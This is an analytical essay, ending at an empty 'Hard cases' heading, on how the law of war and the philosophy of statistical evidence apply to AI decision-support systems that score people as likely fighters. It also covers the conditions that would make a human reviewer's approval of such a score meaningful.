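The Obama administration published a stricter policy in May 2013 for counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities. It required "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Such a standard protects civilians from being wrongly listed as targets only if it also applies to the decision to list them.

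The administration adopted near certainty as policy without conceding that the law required it, and its successor replaced the policy in 2017. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a movement among US military lawyers who are preparing for large-scale war and value speed and commanders' discretion over such policy limits. In her account, they accept the law but want to interpret it as placing fewer limits on commanders in a war for national survival.

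Another standard is what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (Dorsey, 2025) discusses this standard in connection with proportionality, the rule against excessive harm to civilians. The standard makes some allowance for the commander's experience and situation, but an honest conclusion must also be one that a reasonable commander could have reached. An expert manual on air and missile warfare has a similar test for buildings that normally serve civilians. The attacker needs reasonable grounds, based on all the information reasonably available, to believe that such a building has become a military objective.

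A reasonableness test can cover situations that its drafters did not foresee. Its weakness is that people tend to judge what is reasonable by what others do. If most commanders came to accept a software score as sufficient evidence, a commander who relied on one could more easily defend the decision as reasonable.

Schmitt and Schauss oppose any single threshold and favour a sliding scale, in which the certainty required depends on the situation. A sentry who sees a truck speeding towards a crowded base may have to act despite serious doubt, because many people could die if the sentry waits. If a man is asleep at home and poses no immediate threat, there is time to gather more evidence. Schmitt and Schauss use formulas to express how the relevant factors relate, but they warn against treating targeting as a mechanical calculation and decline to say where on the scale an attack becomes lawful.

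Like the cost formula in the previous section, a sliding scale should usually require more certainty for low-ranking suspects than for commanders. It also has the uncomfortable consequence that a shopkeeper whom analysts mistake for a senior commander has less protection than one they mistake for a recruit, because the scale lets a target's importance make up for weak evidence.

In July 2023, the US Department of Defense revised its *Law of War Manual* to require commanders to presume that a person is protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" otherwise. Since 2015, the manual had denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, though it forbade attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". The department's lawyers had argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows, and that enemy fighters would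 exploit it by hiding among civilians.

Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, described this as a legal duty in Articles of War's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). The revision also added a section on feasible ways to verify targets. Krass stressed that the law does not prevent commanders from acting at "the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments. She also stressed that the manual does not necessarily represent the views of the whole US government.

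Critics disagree about how much the revision changed. Nasu and Watts think it goes further than Additional Protocol I, because the presumption applies from the start and not only in cases of doubt. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, considers the changes significant but confusing to implement. The new text requires commanders to start from the presumption but doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be to overcome it. Someone could argue that a score of 90, or even 60, "indicates" that a man is a fighter, and a footnote excludes the formal rules of evidence that might have settled whether such a score is enough. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's unpublished 2026 targeting doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them.

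### Verification when software does the sorting

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Wolf (2025) works out what the duty to verify means for a system like Lavender, without assuming that the press reports about it are accurate. Wolf looks for precautions that a military can take before a name reaches the human reviewer, who is the focus of most legal writing on the subject.

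Wolf divides the process into stages. Officials decide which groups the law allows them to attack, then choose a method of finding the members, such as software or human analysts. They select the features that will mark someone as a member. The software and a reviewer then classify each person, and someone identifies and locates the people on the resulting list. A mistake at any stage can lead to an attack on a civilian, so Wolf argues that the duty to verify must cover them all. His example is a military that carefully establishes that a factory is a lawful target but then bombs from so high that the pilots hit a similar civilian factory. The care taken in choosing the target would be worthless if the law ignored how the attack was carried out.

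Scoring raises a particular problem because the features a system uses may be only proxies for what makes someone a lawful target. Software that detects a man carrying ammunition for an armed group detects the conduct that makes him a target. The law allows soldiers to be attacked because they belong to the army, so a uniform is only a proxy, though a very reliable one in a conventional war. Phone habits are much weaker proxies, so a system must combine many of them.

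In Wolf's example, people who match all ten of a system's features are members 90 percent of the time. For those who match nine, the figure might be 80 or 75 percent, depending on which feature is missing, and for those who match eight it might be 70 percent. Wolf concludes that the commander must work out how many members a stricter requirement would miss and how many civilians it would spare, then decide whether the requirement is feasible.

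Much of this analysis depends on the meaning of "feasible", which lawyers usually define as practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Wolf takes this to mean that a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or members who escape. If 200 of 1,000 flagged people are civilians, a model that halves the errors spares 100 people from being wrongly flagged. If only 10 are civilians, it spares five, which might not justify the same delay.

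Whatever the comparison shows, an attack must still meet the minimum requirements of distinction and proportionality without the precaution. Wolf thinks that a system with an extremely high error rate could make attacks indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, however hard the system would be to improve. Nobody can make either judgement without knowing how often the system is wrong, so he lists measuring its errors as the first precaution in choosing features.

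Wolf uses "rate of false positives" in two senses, which shows how easily that measurement can mislead. He defines it as the share of non-members whom the system flags, which is the false alarm rate, but in his examples it means the share of flagged people who are not members. A commander who heard "a false positive rate of 1 percent" and took it in the second sense could approve a list made up mostly of civilians, like the one in the invented population of a million people.

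In Wolf's view, the reviewer's legal function is to catch wrong flags. The reviewer can do this either by looking at some of the data the software used and judging whether the result seems plausible, or by checking a feature the software did not use, as in the reported check that a Lavender target was male. The value of an extra feature depends on which errors it can reveal. If 100 of 1,000 flagged people are civilians and 10 of those are women, a perfect check of sex removes 10 names and raises precision from 90 to about 91 percent. A military that relied on this check alone would struggle to show that it had done everything feasible.

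### Whether the law should supply a number

Additional Protocol I was written for soldiers who might have seconds to decide and had no calibrated probabilities to consult. States also wanted rules flexible enough for situations ranging from a firefight to a planned air strike. A percentage threshold for certainty would have been hard to agree on and, in most cases, impossible to apply.

Software that lists targets by probability score needs a cutoff. *The law of targeting's mechanisation and objectivisation*, a chapter on military AI, describes a tension between the indeterminacy of targeting law and the clear parameters that AI requires. If the law does not set the cutoff, an officer will choose one, and the public may never learn what it was.

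The best argument for a legal minimum is that a published figure would apply to every unit and would stop commanders from lowering the cutoff below it when they ran short of targets. A state could set the minimum to rule out only the weakest cases, and commanders could still demand more certainty where the situation allowed.

One objection is that a single figure would be too strict for the speeding truck and too lax for the sleeping man. Another is that a military could comply on paper by counting more people as members. The rule would also need a calibrated probability, which positive-unlabelled learning cannot provide by itself.

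Dorsey objects that numbers change how people think. She criticises what she calls quantification logics, the translation of complex legal and ethical judgements into statistical terms, and traces them to the Vietnam War, when the US military rated its progress in the countryside with the Hamlet Evaluation System. The system used measures such as enemy presence and government control. Its results looked objective, but they rested on subjective reports and manipulated data.

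Dorsey's closest precedent for a certainty threshold is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a US commander needed a superior's approval. It was never meant to define how many deaths the law allowed, but she argues that such figures lead officers to regard deaths below the limit as acceptable and to look less hard for ways to avoid them. The Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018, citing their ineffectiveness. A certainty threshold of 90 percent could have the same effect if officers stopped looking for further evidence once a score reached it.

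Dorsey's article is mainly about proportionality, and her argument is strongest there. No measurement can establish whether the deaths of five bystanders would be "excessive", because that is a value judgement. But whether a man belongs to an armed wing is largely a question of fact, and a probability is a sensible way to express uncertainty about it. Dorsey also predicts that algorithmic systems will always lack the flexibility for such decisions. Her point about anchoring does not depend on this prediction, since people can defer too much to a number even if it is good.

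A military could have its commanders quantify errors, as Wolf wants, and still have them resist quantified judgement, as Dorsey wants. It could measure how often its scores are wrong, set a minimum score for putting anyone on the list, and require a reviewer to examine each person above that minimum. Dorsey recommends building pauses into the targeting process for this kind of deliberation, and comparing the civilian harm that planners expected with the harm that occurred.

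### One man with a score of 90

A hypothetical case shows how the rules apply together. Software gives a man a properly calibrated affiliation score of 90 percent. His phone's location indicates that he is at home with his family. The military knows nothing else about him.

Suppose that of every 100 people like him, 90 have some tie to the armed group. Of those 90, 20 are ministry clerks, former fighters and others with looser ties, and 70 belong to the armed wing. Of the 70, 55 have a combat function. The chance that he is a lawful target is 70 percent if any member of the armed wing qualifies, and 55 percent if, as the ICRC holds, only those with a combat function do. If there is also a 5 percent chance that someone else, a civilian, has his phone, the figures fall to about 67 and 52 percent.

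Now suppose an analyst has an hour to check. She can confirm by other means who is in the house, ask what work he does, and look beyond his phone records for evidence of a military role, such as a captured membership list or a reliable informant. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* attributes some civilian deaths to decision-makers who misunderstood how certain the intelligence was, and argues that a better understanding of intelligence work would show them what more they could collect.

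Suppose she confirms his identity, and an hour's search finds such evidence for 80 percent of members of the armed wing and, by mistake, for 10 percent of everyone else. Among 100 men like him, the search finds evidence against 56 of the 70 members and three of the 30 non-members. The chance that this man is a member therefore rises from 70 to about 95 percent if the search finds evidence against him, and falls to about 34 percent if it finds none.

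The check is feasible in Wolf's sense. Checking all 100 men would take 100 hours of work and remove 14 real members from the list, at least until more evidence appeared, but it would also remove 27 of the 30 non-members. An attacker who skipped the check would breach the duty to verify even if the man turned out to be a fighter, because the duty concerns what the attacker does before the attack.

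If the search finds nothing, Article 50 should protect him, since he is more likely than not to be a civilian. If it finds evidence, many lawyers would probably accept 95 percent as reasonable certainty. It is less clearly near certainty, because about one in 20 men with the same result would not be a member. Lawyers who follow the ICRC would also want evidence that he fights. Even if he were a lawful target, the law would still require the commander to take feasible precautions to spare the family and to decide whether the expected harm to them was excessive.

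If there isn't an hour to spare, the answer depends on why time is short. If soldiers see the man aiming a mortar at them, they have strong evidence apart from the score. He is taking a direct part in hostilities, and they could attack him even if his score were 10. If credible intelligence suggests that he is about to fire rockets at a town, a sliding scale would allow more doubt than usual, because people could be killed if the soldiers wait.

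But suppose the only reason for haste is that an aircraft is available now and may not be later. The check may then be infeasible, in which case Article 57 would not require it. The chance that he is a lawful target is still at most 70 percent, and the military would lose little by waiting for another opportunity. Under any of the standards above that demands real confidence, the military should not attack him.

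A military can also cause its own shortage of time by producing more names than its analysts can check. Wolf counts the cost of extra staff as a legitimate military consideration, so his test does not automatically rule out this shortage as an excuse. But he also treats the choice of method as a stage of verification, which means commanders must justify using a fast system when a slower one would flag fewer civilians. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal similarly concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets, and must direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify them.

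### The case that such tools can be lawful

No rule described here forbids using software to find targets. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software must flag more civilians as targets than human analysts do, so a military that chose a more accurate tool over tired or angry people would be taking a precaution. Dorsey also accepts that some systems may have benefits, although she concentrates on their risks in practice.

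Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, makes a similar case for facial recognition. It can help a military confirm that the man in view is the man on its list, although it too relies on a confidence score and a threshold. Andersin notes that poor lighting, movement and awkward camera angles, all common in Gaza, make false matches more likely.

The argument that AI-assisted targeting is lawful depends on how people use the output. Andersin writes in *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* (Articles of War) that facial recognition cannot establish a person's legal status, such as whether he is a civilian or has surrendered. She also argues that a 20-second check of a target's sex could never satisfy the principle of distinction, even if it happened only occasionally.

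Software could do more for verification if militaries also used it to look for reasons not to attack. It could search for signs that a suspect's phone has a new owner, or that the suspect has a civilian job or has left the group, and send those cases to an analyst first. If commanders must use the technical means available to identify targets, a military that had such a tool but did not use it would need to explain why using it was not feasible.

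## Whether a high probability is enough to kill a particular person

The law of war does not specify how probable it must be that a person is a fighter before a military may attack him. Some philosophers doubt that any probability would be high enough if it came only from statistics about people like him. They developed this argument for court cases, where a mistake does not usually kill anyone.

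### The gatecrasher and the compound

In *The Probable and the Provable*, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1977) imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify whether a given spectator paid or climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one spectator for the admission money. The chance that he did not pay is 50.1 percent, and a civil claim normally needs only to be more probable than not, so it seems the organisers should win. In a later article, Cohen wrote that "our intuitions of justice revolt" against that result. By the same reasoning, the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid.

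A higher percentage does not remove the discomfort. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a stadium where only 10 of 1,000 people bought tickets. Convicting one of the crowd of entering without a ticket because of that 99% probability still seems wrong, although convicting him on a video with the same chance of error seems fine. Ross notes that psychologists have found the same reaction in non-philosophers.

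In a wartime version, ten men are in a compound. A military knows that nine are fighters and one is a civilian, but not which one. A sniper picks a man at random and shoots him. There is a 90 percent chance that he was a fighter. If that is enough to justify the shot, it is enough for each of the other nine men too, so the military could plan to shoot all ten while knowing that one is a civilian.

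Applied to affiliation scores, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To kill a man as a fighter, a military needs evidence about him in particular.
2. The share of fighters in a group he belongs to is not evidence about him in particular.
3. An affiliation score is only the share of members among people whose data resemble his.
4. Therefore a score alone is not enough to justify killing him.

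The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### Whether a witness is any better than a percentage

One objection to the second premise is that all evidence is uncertain. Enoch and colleagues compare two lawsuits over a bus accident. In one, a witness who is right about 70 percent of the time identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area. The chance of a mistake is 30 percent in both cases, but courts usually accept the witness's testimony and reject the market-share evidence.

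Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, looks to causation to explain the difference. In her main example, two men who hate a third independently fire shotguns at him. Tice fires 95 pellets and the other man fires five. A single pellet kills the victim, and the chance that it came from Tice is 95 percent. Thomson cites a survey in which more than two thirds of judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 95 percent or less, but she expects readers to be uneasy about convicting Tice of murder.

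In her view, the case lacks evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness says that a cab looked red, the cab's color would explain the testimony. Evidence can also be something that helped cause the disputed fact. If a cab company held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would help explain why one of them caused an accident. The company's share of the town's cabs has neither kind of connection to the accident.

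Thomson argues that this "individualized" evidence is valuable because a jury that has it is not right merely by luck, though she grants that a witness may be less reliable than a good statistic. Someone who holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery has a 95 percent chance of losing, but a friend who knows only this should not tell him "I know you will lose" and advise him to throw the tickets away. By saying so, the friend invites him to rely on the claim, and the more he stands to lose, the surer the friend must be of having something better than odds. Calling a man a militant on a target list invites a commander to rely on the claim in much the same way, whereas calling him 90 percent likely to be one does not, and leaves the commander to ask where the number came from.

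Enoch and colleagues explain the difference through sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably have described a different bus, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70 percent of the buses. The sniper in the compound would have been just as confident if he had happened to aim at the civilian.

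They also point out that a witness's mistake needs an explanation, such as poor light, whereas a 70 percent frequency is bound to be wrong 30 percent of the time. A reviewer can therefore ask how far away an informant was standing and whether he has a grudge, but no such question would help her tell the ten men in the compound apart.

These accounts remain disputed. *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence* is Schmalbeck's direct reply to Thomson. He finds her main argument unconvincing, though he admits he is far from sure it is wrong. Thomson would not accept the second premise for every statistic. She counts a sharp racial difference between a firm's workforce and the local population as individualized evidence for an applicant the firm refused to hire, because an intention to discriminate could explain both the difference and the refusal.

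Evidence about a particular target also sometimes does little to distinguish fighters from civilians. In September 2015, a US-led coalition bombed two homes in Mosul, Iraq, and killed four members of the Razzo family. Drones had watched the site for 95 minutes over three days and recorded unarmed men opening a gate for vehicles, which the coalition interpreted as "access control" at an Islamic State site. In *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, published by Just Security, the legal scholar Adil Haque objects that men open gates at civilian homes too. Evidence that is equally likely at an Islamic State site and a civilian home has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not change the probability that the site is a military target. Haque argues that attackers must look for evidence that does not fit a civilian.

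### Whether a score is only a group frequency

The third premise seems doubtful, because a model may use hundreds of facts about one man's own calls, contacts and movements.

Another of Thomson's examples seems to help the defender of scores. A witness sees a one-legged, left-handed, bald and extremely tall man commit a murder. The defendant, Mullins, fits that description, but if one man in ten million does and there are a billion men, 100 men fit it, and the chance that Mullins is the killer is only 1 percent. Suppose the killer also had a single eye in the middle of his forehead, and Mullins does too. Now the description almost certainly fits nobody else, and Thomson accepts that the evidence is individualized. A few hundred features of phone use would single out almost anyone just as well.

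But the features incriminate Mullins because a witness saw that the killer had them. A unique phone record can identify the phone's owner without showing that the owner is a fighter. Ahmad Zaidan's travels may well have been unique, but his work as a journalist explained them.

Thomson's test works better on the separate features behind a score. If a man's phone contacts a rocket squad just before each launch, membership in the squad would explain the calls. Membership would not explain why he lives in a district where many fighters live. Two men can both score 90, one mainly because of such calls and the other mainly because of his address and age. The third premise is roughly true of the second man and false of the first, and a reviewer who sees only the number cannot tell them apart.

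Sensitivity is also easy to misjudge. It depends on how likely the system would have been to flag this particular man if he had the same family, job and home but had never joined the armed group. That chance can be much higher than the system's error rate for civilians overall. Suppose the system wrongly flags only 1 percent of all civilians, but 40 percent of those who live with a brother who is a militant, as this man does. Had he never joined, his chance of being flagged would have been nearer 40 percent than 1 percent.

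### The expected-harm reply

A more basic challenge to the first premise is the view that an action should be judged by the harm and benefit it can be expected to cause, and that the kind of evidence matters only through its effect on the probabilities. In *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, Krauss (2022) argues that statistics alone can justify a legal verdict. According to *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025), statistical evidence can already be enough for liability in lawsuits over exposure to toxic substances.

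Enoch and colleagues come close to this view, even though they explain what is wrong with statistical evidence. They ask readers to choose which of two criminal court systems their children will live under, one that convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge or one that has no such rule but convicts fewer innocent people. They call choosing the first a kind of fetishism, and they hold that any legal value knowledge has always ranks below accuracy.

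The same choice arises in targeting if human judgement makes more mistakes. Suppose that analysts who study each man's file are right 80 percent of the time and a score alone is right 90 percent of the time. In 1,000 strikes, the analysts would wrongly select 200 civilians and the score 100. Anyone who insists on the analysts must explain to the families of the extra 100 victims why the kind of evidence mattered more than the victims' lives. The Razzo case shows that people can misread what they see. Haque's article also cites an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, who examined more than 100 coalition air strikes in Iraq and found that one in five killed civilians. Some of those civilians were bystanders, so one in five is not a rate of mistaken identity, but the human record against which a machine would be compared is still poor.

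This reply is strong when the number of strikes is the same and someone has measured both error rates fairly. But faster software can increase the number of strikes. If the score produces 5,000 strikes instead of the analysts' 1,000, it wrongly selects 500 civilians instead of 200, despite its lower error rate. It also selects 4,500 fighters instead of 800, so a person who counts only expected harm and benefit might still prefer it. The comparison also leaves out the option of having analysts investigate the people the score selects.

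Enoch and colleagues give one practical reason to distrust statistical evidence, which is that relying on it can weaken people's incentive to obey the law. If 98 percent of the people in a stadium are gatecrashers and the court convicts on that basis, buying a ticket does not protect a visitor from conviction. Similarly, if a man's relatives and address put him above a cutoff, refusing to join the armed group does not make him safer. This matters less if people do not know what raises their scores, or if the scores depend mostly on things that only members do. Where bad incentives are not a problem, Enoch and colleagues see no practical reason to trust statistical evidence less than a witness.

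### Killing someone who is probably innocent

The expected-harm view also has an uncomfortable consequence, which is that it can favour shooting someone who is probably innocent. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a man is about to kill ten people, and an 80 percent chance that he is an ordinary civilian. On average, shooting him would save two lives and kill 0.8 innocent people, so the expected harm is lower if he is shot.

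Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, argues that legal standards that simply balance military and humanitarian considerations ignore that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. He proposes that, whatever the military gain, a soldier must at least reasonably believe that the target is a combatant. His later article for Just Security requires that belief to rest on "a clear preponderance of reliable evidence". Beyond that minimum, the worse a mistake would be, the more certain the soldier must be. For the targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat, Haque requires conclusive reason to believe that he is a combatant, except in rare cases. Soldiers who cannot reach the required certainty, or will not take the risks needed to reach it, must hold their fire.

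A man asleep at home with a score of 90 falls under the stricter rule, and a one-in-ten chance that he is a civilian is hard to reconcile with conclusive reason. In *Deontological Distinction in War*, Ferzan (2019) would replace Haque's minimum with a preponderance of the evidence, because belief-based tests raise conceptual and practical problems. If that means more than 50 percent, the man in the compound passes the minimum, and Cohen's puzzle arises again. Ferzan also argues that giving the difference between killing and letting die extra weight above the minimum counts that difference twice.

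*Risky Killing* (Lazar, 2017) argues that killing an innocent person is a graver wrong the likelier it was that he was innocent. In one example, a demolition worker named Allie blows up a building to stop a sniper who is firing at a rally, but the man she kills was only holding a camera. In one version, she had good evidence and put the chance that he was innocent at 1 percent. In another, she could barely see him and put it at 80 percent. She kills an innocent man in both versions, but Lazar holds that she wrongs him more in the second because, he argues, her willingness to kill someone who is very likely to be innocent shows less respect for his life and makes his safety depend more on luck.

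On this account, lowering the cutoff leads the military to kill more civilians and to wrong each civilian killed at the cutoff more gravely. When an officer moves it from 95 to 60 percent, the chance that a person at the cutoff is innocent rises from 5 to 40 percent. Lazar thinks that the wrong grows faster as innocence becomes more likely. The probability that counts is the one the officer sincerely believes, so pretending to believe a number does not lessen the wrong. This is awkward when software gives officers inflated numbers. An officer who honestly trusts a false 95 commits a lesser wrong than one who knows that the true figure is 60, even though the victim was equally likely to be innocent in both cases.

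*In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) considers whether killing should require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, as criminal punishment does, and concludes that such a threshold faces insurmountable obstacles. Lazar finds more promise in a decision theory that gives duties and rights their proper weight.

### What a reviewer would have to find

These views set different requirements for someone reviewing a man with a score of 90 who poses no immediate threat. Thomson wrote about trials, so the table extends her view to killing.

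| View | What the reviewer needs | Whether a higher score could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | A probability high enough for the benefits to outweigh the harms | Yes |
| Thomson | Evidence causally connected to his being a fighter | Only if the features behind the score have that connection |
| Enoch and colleagues | Accuracy first, then evidence that preserves good incentives | Usually |
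| Haque | Conclusive reason to believe that he is a combatant | Only if it left almost no room for doubt |
| Lazar | A probability high enough to justify risking a grave wrong | Yes |

Suppose the reviewer can get either a better model of the same phone data, which would raise the probability that the man is a fighter from 90 to 98 percent, or a report from an informant who says he saw the man carrying rockets. If such informants report this about 70 percent of fighters and 10 percent of civilians, and their mistakes are unrelated to the phone data, the report raises the odds from 9:1 to 63:1, which is also about 98 percent. Someone who cares only about expected harm should value the two equally. On Thomson's view, the informant supplies something that the model may not.

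In practice, a reviewer who aims to minimize expected harm should usually prefer the informant as well. The better model's 98 percent may be badly calibrated, and an informant who knows the man's face could expose a mistake that both models share, such as linking a phone to him after it has changed hands.

The views lead to different decisions when there is no informant and the score rests only on the man's resemblance to known members. A reviewer who counts only expected harm may then approve him as a target if the probability is high enough, but one who follows Thomson has to reject him even at 99 percent.

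## What makes human review meaningful

A reviewer can act on any of these views only if she has evidence to weigh and the power to reject a name. Governments have argued since the early 2010s about what people must contribute to a decision to use force, but mostly in talks about autonomous weapons.

### From controlling weapons to reviewing recommendations

Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it soon spread to the United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. For a weapon that finds its own targets, control usually means that people limit what it may attack, where and for how long, and can stop it if something goes wrong.

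Users of an AI decision support system already control the weapon, but they can stop reaching their own conclusions. Blanchard and Bruun therefore argue that safeguards for such software must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output. If users approve whatever appears on the screen, the software in effect becomes an autonomous weapon. Nadibaidze and colleagues think the focus on weapons has drawn attention away from other military uses of AI that may matter more. They recommend guidance and training to help users assess the software's output critically.

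States at the Geneva talks have agreed on wording but not on what it means. In September 2025 delegates debated the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later the expert group adopted a text by consensus. Its chair said that the text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of war, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia replied that states should choose the forms of control, and Austria complained of deletions and late changes by a few delegations. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon.

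The US Department of Defense uses a different phrase. Its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive's 2023 revision was "not a major policy change", and the Arms Control Association noted that the revision again left the phrase undefined.

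"Control" suggests that someone can direct a weapon or stop it. A commander can exercise "judgment" much earlier, for example by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. The American rule also concerns design, and a system can allow its operator to exercise judgment even if the operator never does.

For part of 2026, it was unclear whether the rule would survive. In March, Human Rights Watch said in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a Pentagon memo had apparently removed it, but in May, Lyngaas reported for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the directive was still in effect. In June, after the White House ordered a rewrite, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision support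 systems.

A bill that a Senate committee approved the same month would make the phrase more specific. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would require people to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that it does not describe what that judgment would look like.

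An article on The Cove, an Australian Army forum for professional discussion, compares the phrases Australia's allies use. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while 42 states have called for meaningful human control. The article regards the allies' versions as closely related because they are all based on the same law of war. None of the phrases specifies what an officer must do when a name appears on a screen.

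### Signature, check, judgement and responsibility

People use "human review" to mean at least four things. A signature records that a person approved a strike. In a check, the reviewer compares a name with some criterion and rejects the name if it doesn't meet it. An independent human judgement is a conclusion that a person reaches from the evidence and that could differ from the software's. Responsibility means that someone has to answer for the result.

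Each can exist without the others. An officer may sign 50 names without opening a file. He may check that each target is male without judging whether the man is a fighter. An analyst may study a file for a day and reach a careful conclusion that her commander ignores. The commander may then face an inquiry over a strike on a civilian, even though the report he received gave him no way to spot the mistake.

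Official assurances often address whether a human approves a strike, when critics are asking whether that approval gives humans control. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. That would be true even if an officer merely signed off on each strike. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

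A Pentagon official also told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with the operator and the chain of command. Few people dispute this, but a military can punish an officer for a wrong strike without having given him the means to prevent it. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. This overstates the law, because commanders can also be liable for what they failed to supervise. The argument is more convincing as a point about incentives, since the threat of punishment makes a reviewer more careful only if being careful could change the outcome.

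### When the score is already the decision

A European court has considered when a score leaves little for the person who formally decides to judge. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, and the agency withheld the details as a trade secret. EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision.

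In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores. SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, held that it had not made the decision. On that view, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

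The ruling does not govern military targeting, which lies outside that law, but its test can still be applied there. The test is how closely the outcome follows the score, regardless of who formally decides. By that test, if officers approved nearly every name Lavender flagged and looked at almost nothing else, the score determined the decision, even though officers formally made it.

The test is also harder to evade than a ban on using a score as the sole basis for a decision, which an organisation can satisfy by adding even a trivial second step. The US Department of Homeland Security has rules of both kinds, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. It forbids staff to rely solely on AI output for an arrest, and it requires human oversight wherever the output is "a principal basis" for a decision with serious effects. A 2026 revision allows its chief AI officer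 to waive either rule.

Reviewers who almost always agree with the software may still be reviewing its flags meaningfully. If 99 percent of flags were correct, a careful reviewer would approve about 99 percent of them. An inspector also needs to know whether the reviewer could have recognised the 1 percent that were wrong.

### Conditions that an inspector could test

A review is meaningful if the reviewer had a realistic chance of stopping a wrong recommendation. This depends on conditions that an outsider with access to the files and staff could test.

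| Condition | What an inspector could ask |
|---|---|
| Access to the evidence | Can the reviewer open the records behind the score and see which mattered most? |
| Corroboration | Does the file contain any, and has someone confirmed that it is independent? |
| Time | Can the reviewer read the file and follow up a doubt before the deadline? |
| Competence | Can the reviewer explain what the score measures, and find known errors in practice files? |
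| Authority to refuse | Does a refusal stop the strike, and what happened to the careers of people who refused? |
| Record of refusals | Does the military log each refusal with its reason, and later find out whether it was right? |

Access to the evidence behind a score lets a reviewer examine that evidence, while corroboration adds to it. With access, she might notice that a man's high score rests on a single phone, and that the phone changed hands last month. She also needs access to check that corroboration is new, because an informant's report adds little if it has already raised the man's score.

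The time a commander needs for meaningful review depends on how much review others have already done. The Cove's article describes a hypothetical commander who receives a recommendation with a confidence of 0.94 and has 90 seconds to authorise a strike. His legal officer has 30 seconds to advise him. An allied intelligence team has studied the target's movements for 16 hours, but the commander has never met its members. Ninety seconds could be enough if the team had made an independent judgement and the commander could see what it was based on. If the team had spent those 16 hours only organising the software's output, nobody in the chain would have reviewed the target properly.

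The article ends by reminding officers that they can say no. That authority is easy to grant on paper, but an officer whose superiors shout for more targets, as +972 Magazine's source B. described, faces consequences for every refusal even if the rules allow it. A good test of whether a reviewer's approval is really necessary is whether the strike lapses when the deadline passes and nobody has reviewed the file. If the strike goes ahead anyway, the reviewer has only a chance to object.

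The article also proposes procedures that units could try. In one, an operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorising a strike. This would show that the commander had heard the score, but not that he had any reason to believe it. A more useful proposal is a list of questions for the legal officer, beginning with whether the unit can identify the target as lawful on evidence independent of the AI, which excludes the score.

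Such conditions matter most when the score is the main reason for suspecting someone, and in those cases there is usually time to meet them. Soldiers in a firefight might be unable to meet them, but they act on what they see rather than on a score. Even when all the conditions are met, reviewers may miss mistakes, because people with good evidence and enough time can still defer to a machine.

### Hard cases

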